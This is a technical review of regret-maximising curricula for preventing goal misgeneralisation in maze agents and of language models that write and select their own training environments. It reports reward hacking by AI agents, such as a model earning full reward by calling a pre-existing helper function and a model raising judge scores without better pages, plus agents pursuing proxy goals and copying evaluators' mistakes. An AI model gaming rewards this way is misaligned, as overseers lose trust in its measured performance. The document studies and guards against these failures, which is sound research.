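Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that a regret-maximising teacher can prevent goal misgeneralisation. They call the intended goal the true goal and the coincidental one the proxy goal. On most training levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On a separating level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does worse than it could on the true goal. The argument has five steps:

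1. Separating levels are rare in training but common afterwards.
2. Training is imperfect, so it may end with any policy whose average return is close to the best.
3. Rare levels contribute little to the average, so a policy that pursues the proxy goal may be close enough.
4. That policy has high regret on separating levels, where a better policy would earn much more.
5. A teacher that maximises regret therefore shows separating levels more often, until the student pursues the true goal.

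Suppose one training level in 1,000 is a separating level. The mouse gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and a mouse that heads for the corner never comes across cheese placed elsewhere.

| | Corner-seeking mouse | Cheese-seeking mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the other 999 levels | 1 | 1 |
| Return on the separating level | 0 | 1 |
| Average return in training | 0.999 | 1 |
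| Largest regret | 1 | 0 |
| Average return if all later levels are separating | 0 | 1 |

The two mice differ by 0.001 in average return and by 1 in largest regret. With random sampling, only about 23% of batches of 256 levels would contain a level on which their returns differ. A teacher with access to the exact regrets would show the corner-seeking mouse only those levels.

### The formal result and its conditions

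Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share afterwards. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and on each separating level some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about training that ends within ε of its objective:

- If α ≤ ε, a policy can be within ε of the best average return in training, yet pursue the proxy goal afterwards and fall more than βC short of the best return.
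- If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, it falls at most ε short of the best return afterwards, whatever the mix of levels.

In the mouse example, α is 0.001, β is 1, and C can be any number below 1, such as 0.99. With ε = 0.001, maximising average return allows a loss of more than 0.99, while minimising the largest regret limits the loss to 0.001. The result for average return shows only that the wrong policy is acceptable under that objective, not that training will find it.

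The proof for regret relies on the student seeing the whole level, which means a single policy could play every level perfectly and have no regret on any of them. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore 0, and a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers missing skills as well as wrong goals.

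The guarantee also relies on strong conditions. The sets of levels, states and actions must be finite, the later levels must belong to the teacher's level space, and the reward must measure the true goal on all of them. The teacher must also find the levels with the highest regret. If the regret it achieves is δ below the maximum, the permitted loss at equilibrium rises from ε to ε + δ. When the student sees only part of the level, irreducible regret can weaken the guarantee further, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest Beukman and colleagues' refinement as a remedy.

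### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the argument in 13 × 13 mazes that the student could see in full.

| Task | Reward | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed independently | Reach the dish |
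| Keys and chests | 1 per chest opened, using up a key | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

These categories are approximate because a random draw can put the cheese in the corner or behind walls. The share of separating levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at 0% and 100%.

The teachers were domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. The regret-based teachers used one of two estimates:

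- Max-latest subtracts the student's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved on the level. It resembles MaxMC but uses measured returns instead of the value function's predictions.
- Oracle-latest replaces the highest return so far with the exact best return, which a program computes by searching the maze. In the keys task, the search compares 21,600 possible orders of collection.

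Students trained for 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million in the keys task, then played 256 separating levels.

### What the teachers achieved

With domain randomisation, separating levels had to make up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task, for students to learn the true goal. At lower shares, students kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. They still did well on ordinary levels, but on separating levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

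In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when separating levels made up 1% of the random levels, and some worked with a smaller share. ACCEL with the exact best return did well in all three tasks at every share above zero. At a share of 1 in 100,000, its settings imply that it drew only about 16 separating levels among some 1.6 million random ones in each run of the cheese task, so most of the students' practice on such levels must have come from replays and edited copies.

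The regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation, but extra time alone does not explain their advantage. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomisation to 1.5 billion steps. Students gradually learned the true goal when one level in 1,000 was separating, but when separating levels were rarer, they still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

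According to the summary in the Reinforcement Learning Journal's *Cover Pages* (2025), the researchers did not analyse statistical significance. The large differences are convincing for these mazes, but the exact thresholds are less certain and depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in a modified version of CoinRun.

### Which goal the student prefers

The thresholds also depend on which goal is easier for the student to learn. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times in the student's input and the cheese's position once, to encourage the student to follow the dish. When they encoded both once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomisation much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

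Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences in more detail in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two stages with different goals. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They fitted a single score per object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even where training had not determined them.

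Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new goal's other feature. A student that trains for a long time on ordinary levels might therefore keep its preference for the corner after the teacher finds separating levels. But the training mazes in this comparison contained only one object, so nothing penalised the old preference. Separating levels do penalise it, which should make it easier to unlearn.

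### Where the regret-based methods failed

The theoretical guarantee does not depend on how rare separating levels are, but the practical results did. Robust PLR, which cannot edit levels, was the least robust of the regret-based methods when it used max-latest. When the generator produced no separating levels, neither robust PLR nor the main version of ACCEL had any to replay. ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, but those edits could easily produce separating levels.

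Abdel Sadek and colleagues also moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze and found that some trained policies reached it in most positions but failed in others.

The clearest failure was in the keys task, where ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose a student on a separating level spends its time collecting keys and only ever opens one of the three chests. Its highest and average returns are both 1, so max-latest gives a regret of 0, although the true regret is 2. On an ordinary level where it opens two or three chests equally often, max-latest gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the teacher prioritises the ordinary level.

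Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar explanation: students rarely achieve high returns by chance when chests are scarce. They suspect that ACCEL's flexibility worsened the problem by letting it follow the wrong estimates further than robust PLR could. ACCEL succeeded in the same task when it used the exact best return.

### Would other scores notice?

The same difficulty affects most of the scores that teachers use in practice. The table gives their values for a separating level in the corner task, for a mouse that confidently predicts a return of 1 throughout the episode. As in the earlier calculations, γ and λ are 1. The figures are illustrative, not published results.

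| Score | Mouse has never reached the cheese | Mouse reaches it in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0.95 |
| Absolute value loss | 1 | 0.95 |
| PVL | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | −1 | 0 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 0.95 |
| MNA with the zero-score rule | 0 | 0.95 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.05 |

Until the mouse first reaches the cheese, only absolute value loss detects the problem, and it would give the same score to a maze where the cheese is walled in. Max-latest and MNA work well after a first success. In the corner task, the mouse may first reach the cheese by chance, which probably helps explain why max-latest worked better there than in the keys task.

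Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a second policy, as PAIRED does, or with help from a value function. But if the second policy also went to the corner, the estimated regret would be 0.

They also expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding or building high-regret levels. That is plausible if the teacher can measure regret accurately, which max-latest did not do in the keys task.

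### Levels that nobody can build or judge

A regret-maximising teacher cannot correct a wrong goal if no level it can choose separates that goal from the intended one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in all training conditions but very different ones elsewhere. A training method that does not favour one fully capable agent over another may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal. Maximising regret does not help, because the wrong policy has a regret of 0 on every level the teacher can choose.

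Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that separating levels are available for training, but not that anyone knows which levels these are. They argue that simulators and learned models of the world can already produce a very wide range of situations. They accept that if every available level is ordinary, other methods may be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

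The level space may not need to include every position of the cheese. In another experiment, the cheese was always within a square around the corner in the separating levels used for training, but could be anywhere in the test levels. Students trained by regret-based teachers still pursued the cheese in some cases, whereas domain randomisation did poorly for every size of square. The formal guarantee does not cover test levels outside the teacher's level space, so this result is evidence only about these mazes.

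The reward must also be correct on the levels that separate the two goals. Suppose a faulty sensor in the mouse's maze gives the reward for reaching the corner, no matter where the cheese is. The teacher would then calculate a regret of 0 for the corner-seeking mouse and a high regret for the cheese-seeking one, and it would train the student to go to the corner.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. The correct answer and the engineer's answer differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Leaving such code out of training makes it ambiguous which answer the agent should aim to give, but including it introduces wrong marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that if agents can learn the pattern of an evaluator's mistakes in training, every fully capable agent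 will copy the evaluator's judgements.

In a maze, a program can put the cheese anywhere and check whether the mouse reached it, so separating levels are easy to build and reward correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there.

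## Language models that write their own training environments

In a maze, a fixed simulator checks whether the student has reached the goal, so a teacher can pick a useless level but not an incorrect one. When the student is a language model, a level may be a maths question, a puzzle or an office task with software tools. Another language model can write the level as a program that sets up the task, responds to each action and computes the reward. The level space then has no practical limit, because it includes every program that model can produce. However, the program may reject correct answers, reward incorrect ones or set a task that nobody can finish.

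According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a generated environment is correct if its state changes by valid rules, its task has a solution that the student can legally carry out, and its checking code gives reliable rewards. Regret, learnability and the other scores rely on these conditions being met.

### Why GRPO needs mixed results

Many language models now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value function. The model answers the same question n times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

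advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gets two of eight answers right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the question does not change the model.

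PVL, MaxMC and MNA all need a value function, which GRPO doesn't train, so a teacher cannot compute them directly under GRPO. Learnability takes little extra computation, because the model already makes several attempts at each question. But on a question like the key level, all eight attempts fail in 85% of groups, and the estimated learnability is then zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and the average squared advantage is 1 in every group with mixed results. A question that the model almost never solves can therefore change the model as much as one it solves half the time, provided at least one attempt succeeds.

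### Choosing questions by learnability

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, select questions from an existing dataset before each training step:

1. The program draws four times as many questions as the batch needs.
2. The model attempts each question eight times.
3. The program computes p̂(1 − p̂) from these attempts and keeps the quarter of the questions with the highest scores.
4. The model trains on them, and the program draws a new set.

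Sampling For Learnability keeps its selected levels for many updates, but Foster and colleagues found that reusing a buffer this way made language models overfit badly.

Their argument for the score starts from the straight-line approximation that also underlies PACE. If g is the gradient of the model's average reward and β is the learning rate, one step improves the reward by about β‖g‖². For algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, they show under certain assumptions that:

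β‖g‖² ≤ β × S × p(1 − p)

Here S is the average squared size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The right-hand side is only an upper limit, so a question with low learnability cannot produce a large improvement unless S is large. A question with high learnability may still produce no improvement. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model whether a coin has just landed heads or tails. Their theorem therefore does not prove their conclusion that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement.

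The method was tested on two small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the table, the speed-up is how many times fewer steps the model needed with selection to match the best accuracy reached without it. VinePPO is a version of PPO that replaces the value function with extra attempts.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Speed-up in steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 | 19.1% → 21.8% |
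| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 1.9 | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed maths problems) | 1.5 | 35.5% → 37.1% |

The speed-ups are smaller when measured in time instead of steps, because selection makes each step longer. With PPO, it lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps became about a twofold saving in time. With VinePPO, selection added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step, because VinePPO already makes hundreds of attempts per question.

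Selection did not prevent overfitting either. On GSM8K, accuracy approached 95% on the training questions but stayed below 60% on the test questions. As the VinePPO model improved on GSM8K, few questions remained that it solved only some of the time, so Foster and colleagues had to double the number of candidate questions. They also tried the method on a model that had already trained heavily on the same dataset. Many questions still had high learnability for that model, but training on them hardly improved it.

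### How SPADE designs and solves environments

A model that has used up its questions needs new ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have a single language model act as both teacher and student, with different instructions for each role. As the designer, it writes environments in Python. As the student, it tries to solve them. In the version that trains on games, each cycle works as follows:

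1. The designer receives a passage from a collection of 15,000 maths and science documents, along with earlier environments that had high regret. It writes a new game based on an idea in the passage.
2. The program checks that the code runs. If it doesn't, the designer tries again, up to five times.
3. The same model reads the finished code and writes a hint of a few sentences for the student.
4. The student plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The program then computes:

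   hint-based regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

5. The student trains on its plays without the hint. After four rounds of training on a set of 24 games, the program updates the designer, which writes a new set.

The student with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In a game about an optical fibre, the hint raised the average return from 0 to 1, so the estimated regret was 1. In a game about adjusting audio, it raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, for an estimated regret of 0.35. The hinted plays increase the student's playing time by about a quarter.

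If the hint made the student play perfectly, this estimate would be right on all five example levels. A hint saying where the key is would raise the success rate on the key level from 0.02 to 1. No hint would help on the impossible level, and a hint written before the toss on the coin-flip level could not include the result.

### The reward the designer actually receives

Liu and colleagues did not train the designer on regret alone. They replace negative regrets with 0 and rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1, using a scale of 0.15. The designer's reward is then:

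designer's reward = 0.4 × rescaled regret + 0.6 × band score

The band score is 1 if the student wins between 40% and 60% of its plays without the hint, and it falls linearly outside that range. The figures in the table illustrate this calculation for the five example levels and are not published results. They are based on the assumptions that any regret above 0.15 counts as 1 after rescaling and that the band score reaches 0 when the win rate is 25 percentage points outside the band.

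| Level | True regret | Band score | Reward with a perfect hint | Reward with a useless hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Key | 0.98 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Even with perfect hints, the designer gets a higher reward for the coin-flip level, where there is nothing to learn, than for the key level. The designer's reward is therefore closer to learnability than to regret. Regret mainly separates environments with similar win rates.

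With only sixteen plays of each kind, luck can also affect the score a lot. On a level decided by a coin flip, the hinted plays would beat the others by more than 0.15 about 19% of the time, and the level would earn the full regret component even though the hint made no difference. Random outcomes are a realistic concern in generated games, since one of the designer's prompts includes an example trading game in which prices move partly at random.

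### Results with a 30-billion-parameter model

Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with two fixed sets of environments: a pool that the untrained model had written in advance, and RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty. Each method started from the same 30-billion-parameter model and trained it for 400 rounds. The table groups eight benchmarks, none of which the designer trained on. The maths column averages two contests, and the puzzle column averages four categories of generated puzzles.

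| Training | Maths contests | Science | Coding | Puzzles | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 38.3 | 50.2 |
| Pool written in advance | 67.5 | 70.9 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 63.4 | 69.8 | 42.5 | 46.3 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 68.6 | 75.8 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

SPADE's average gain over the untrained model was 13.2 points on the puzzles, which are the tests most similar to the games it trained on, and 2.9 points on the other four tests. Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which probably raises the result a little, and the tables don't report variation between runs.

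SPADE's lead over RLVE was narrower for smaller models, at 1.6 points with 4 billion parameters and 1.7 with 8 billion. In a separate experiment, the designer wrote tasks involving simulated software tools. The 30-billion-parameter model improved by 3.6 to 13.9 points on three tool-use benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues did not retrain it on a fixed set of tool environments for comparison.

### Which parts of SPADE mattered

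The ablations used the 30-billion-parameter model and the same eight benchmarks:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer's reward replaced by a "learning potential" score | 55.9 |
| Two types of reasoning skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No source documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
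| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The source documents kept the games varied. Without them, the designer at one stage wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 consecutive times. In the last row, training on the model's own environments made the student much worse than no training. That version also lacked the memory, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of designer training.

The comparison of rewards does not isolate the effect of regret either. Learning potential scores an environment by how far the student's return is from its recent average for that type of skill. If that average is near 0.5, mastered and impossible environments both score highly, so learning potential is a weak alternative to compare with regret. Liu and colleagues do not report a version with only the 40–60% band, which would show how much the hints contribute.

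Full SPADE also used much of its training budget on unhelpful games. Late in training, the student won between 20% and 80% of its plays on only about a third of the games. That share rose during training, but it fell or collapsed in the ablated versions.

### Misleading hints and hints that say too much

A hint can make the student play worse. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, average hint-based regret was below 0 for long stretches of training. True regret is never negative, so the hints must have been misleading or the estimates very noisy. Replacing negative values with 0 prevents the designer from losing reward over a bad hint, but then the regret component does little to identify useful environments. Both models still improved, by 5.2 and 5.7 points on average, which suggests that the band was responsible for much of the improvement.

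A hint can also be too helpful. Suppose a player must enter a four-digit code that is written into the game's program, and the game gives no clues. A hint that states the code raises the return from almost 0 to 1, but there is no general skill for the student to learn. SPADE's prompt forbids the hint writer from revealing the exact answer, but the validation checks apply only to the environment, not to the hint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint in the fibre game gave away the correct pattern of measurements "almost outright".

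Two other features limit the damage. If the program draws the code at random in each episode, the hint cannot reveal it, because the hint writer is given only the program's source. A game that the student never wins without the hint earns at most 0.4. The band therefore protects against hints that reveal too much, and regret gives some protection against coin flips.

Liu and colleagues prove that, at any equilibrium of an idealised version of SPADE, the student plays every valid environment optimally without hints. The proof assumes that every hint lets the student achieve the best possible return, and that one policy can learn to match that return in every environment without hints. The first assumption fails when hints are misleading, and the second fails when two environments look identical but need opposite actions, as the T-shaped corridors do. The proof also treats each environment's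 hint as fixed, so it does not cover a designer that learns to write more revealing hints.

### Faulty reward code

Basic errors are common in generated environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studies websites written by language models for training web agents. Only 48.6% of the original tasks were feasible within a limited number of steps, and three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%. Agents trained on the unrepaired sites learned poorly because errors in the sites caused many of their failures.

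SPADE's instructions for tool-use environments warn the designer about several ways in which reward code goes wrong:

- A condition is already true at the start, so the student gets credit for doing nothing. For example, a task to restock monitors until there are at least five might begin with eight.
- The code looks for information in the wrong format. It might search for the word "laptop" in a list of order records instead of inside each record, and so never find it. The prompt describes mismatches of this kind as the most common cause of unsolvable tasks.
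- The student cannot know what the code wants. The user asks for a visit "next week", but the code accepts only dates after an unstated threshold.

For games, SPADE's validation loads the program, starts an episode and tries a few actions. This catches crashes but not wrong answer keys. Tool-use environments go through two more checks. The first rejects an environment if one of its success conditions causes an error at the start of the task under every random seed tested. In the second, a language model looks for success conditions that the student cannot meet, cannot work out or has already met.

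Hint-based regret catches some of the remaining errors. If the code never gives a reward, or always gives one, the hint doesn't change the reward. But if the program contains a wrong answer, the hint writer may read it in the code and guide the student towards it. The regret would then be high, and the student would train to give the wrong answer.

*Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the language model that writes each task also writes a solution, and the task enters the training pool only if this solution earns full reward. This shows that full reward is attainable, but the solution and the tests could share the same mistake. The check also cannot detect unintended shortcuts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model had to write programs that a verifier could prove correct. Some tasks included a helper function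 that already did the required work, so the model earned full reward by calling it.

### Quarantine when two scores diverge

In some tasks, code cannot fully check success. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to build and repair web pages. In some environments, programs damage good pages in known ways, such as by reducing contrast or disturbing spacing, and the model has to repair them. In others, it has to build a new page. The reward combines automatic measurements with judgments from language models.

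Before training, each candidate measurement had to pass four tests. It had to match expert designers' judgments on at least 85% of pairs of pages, change correctly when a page was deliberately damaged or repaired, resist pages built to exploit it, and give stable results. Seven of the 16 automatic measurements and 6 of the 10 judged qualities passed. Alignment and the prominence of the main button were among those that failed.

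During training, the program compares the judges' scores with an independent score from experts or from a judge that the reward does not use. It quarantines an environment for human review if, over a set number of steps:

slope of the judges' score > 0 and slope of the independent score ≤ 0

For example, if the judges' score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while the experts' score stays at 0.55, the model has probably learned to raise the judges' score without making better pages. The rule is sensitive to noise. If the true independent score is flat, random variation will make its measured slope positive about half the time, and a single check will then miss the problem. Choubey and colleagues report no unresolved quarantines, but they did not train a version without the rule, so its benefit is unclear.

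They also measured how much reward the model could earn without solving the task, and set a limit of 0.4. Three of the seven kinds of environment exceeded it. In one, the model had to adapt a desktop page for phones, but an untouched page earned 0.48 because its buttons and links still worked. They corrected the scoring so that only relevant improvements counted.

The environments adjusted their difficulty towards a 50% success rate, which meant that 86% of GRPO groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 55% for a fixed set of tasks. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60% of 400 comparisons on unfamiliar kinds of task (95% interval 55% to 65%). But pages for different briefs became slightly more alike. The quarantine rule could easily miss this, since each page might still look good on its own.

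### Writing levels for a fixed game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* avoids some of these problems by limiting what the language model can write. In its method, DiCode, the language model writes levels for the game Craftax, and a separate, conventional reinforcement learning agent trains on them. The model's code can change the starting position, the agent's equipment, the creatures nearby and rules such as how much damage an attack does, and the game's own engine runs the result. Each level's goal is a combination of achievements that the game already tracks, so the model does not have to invent a test for success.

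To make a new level, the program picks a parent that the agent solves at least half the time. It skips parents with any descendant that the agent solves at least a quarter of the time, and favours parents with high learnability. The language model receives the parent's description and the agent's success rates, describes a new level and then writes its code. In one case, the agent had become good at making iron armour with materials and workstations close by. The model wrote a new level without that help and with a longer list of goals.

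At first, the agent often ignored a level's goal because Craftax gives frequent rewards for simple things such as eating. The resulting low success rate made the level look too hard. DiCode therefore ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal and gives it a bonus of at least twice its recent average return in the full game.

After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 over eight runs, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline, ordinary training on random Craftax worlds. That baseline did at least as well as PLR, Sampling For Learnability and domain randomisation. DiCode's agents also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes, while no baseline agent ever did. The comparison reflects DiCode's larger level space as well as its way of choosing levels, because the other teachers could only select random seeds for the terrain.

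In further tests, the return was 42.82 when the language model could set goals but not change the world. It was 41.12, no better than ordinary training, when the model could change the world but received no information about the agent. Choosing parents at random gave a return of 46.44, but the success rate against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%.

DiCode checks new levels only by running them briefly, so impossible levels can pass this check. The paper also acknowledges that learnability is a weak score for levels with random outcomes, and suggests adding learning progress to the score.

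### Choosing from a fixed pool

The alternative is to build and check a set of environments once and then decide which to use. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments for models that work from images as well as text, and asked whether a model should train on all of them. Their method adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of:

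gain = λ₁ × new abilities − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

The λs set the weight of each part. GPT-5 identifies the abilities, such as locating a target in an image, from recordings of models playing each environment. Redundancy is the new environment's similarity to the closest environment already chosen. Conflict is high when training on the new environment would push the model's parameters in the opposite direction from training on one already in the set, so the T-shaped corridors would have the maximum conflict.

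This procedure chose 30 environments. The table gives results on environments outside the pool for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Single-turn results are success rates, and multi-turn results are normalised returns.

| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
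| Random 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| Selected 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| Selected 30, with fading help | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

After training on all 200 environments, the smaller model did worse on multi-turn tasks than it had before training. Each set used the same total computation, so the model practiced less on each environment in the full pool. But training on the random 30 did no better on multi-turn tasks, so the choice of environments mattered too. Without the conflict term, the smaller model's multi-turn result fell from 12.2 to 6.8.

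In the last row, Zhu and colleagues first give the model text that describes the image and the rules, then gradually remove this help as the model improves. The student trains with this help, whereas SPADE uses similar help to measure what the student could achieve.

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set, however well chosen. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) used hand-written puzzle generators with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question, as a middle course between fixed sets and free-form code. The generator computes the correct answer, so the teacher can change the difficulty without writing new reward code. They estimated regret as 1 minus the success rate, or as 0 if the model never solves the question. Rutherford and colleagues had also tried this estimate.

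Faro and colleagues keep a buffer of settings and replay those with high regret. They add new settings both at random and by slightly changing stored ones. The table shows accuracy on the dice questions after 500 training steps, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed settings, chosen uniformly | 31.9% |
| Fixed settings, chosen by regret (PLR) | 31.2% |
| Fixed settings, best selection method | 33.3% |
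| Regret, with new random settings | 33.5% |
| Uniform choice, with small changes | 47.1% |
| Regret, with small changes | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

With fixed settings, better selection made almost no difference, and progress stopped after 100 to 200 steps. Regret helped only when the teacher could also make small changes to the settings it chose. The gains were smaller in three shorter experiments with other puzzles, about 4 to 6 percentage points over the best baseline. Faro and colleagues note that the method works only where someone has built a generator with adjustable settings, which rules out many of the tasks that SPADE's designer can write.
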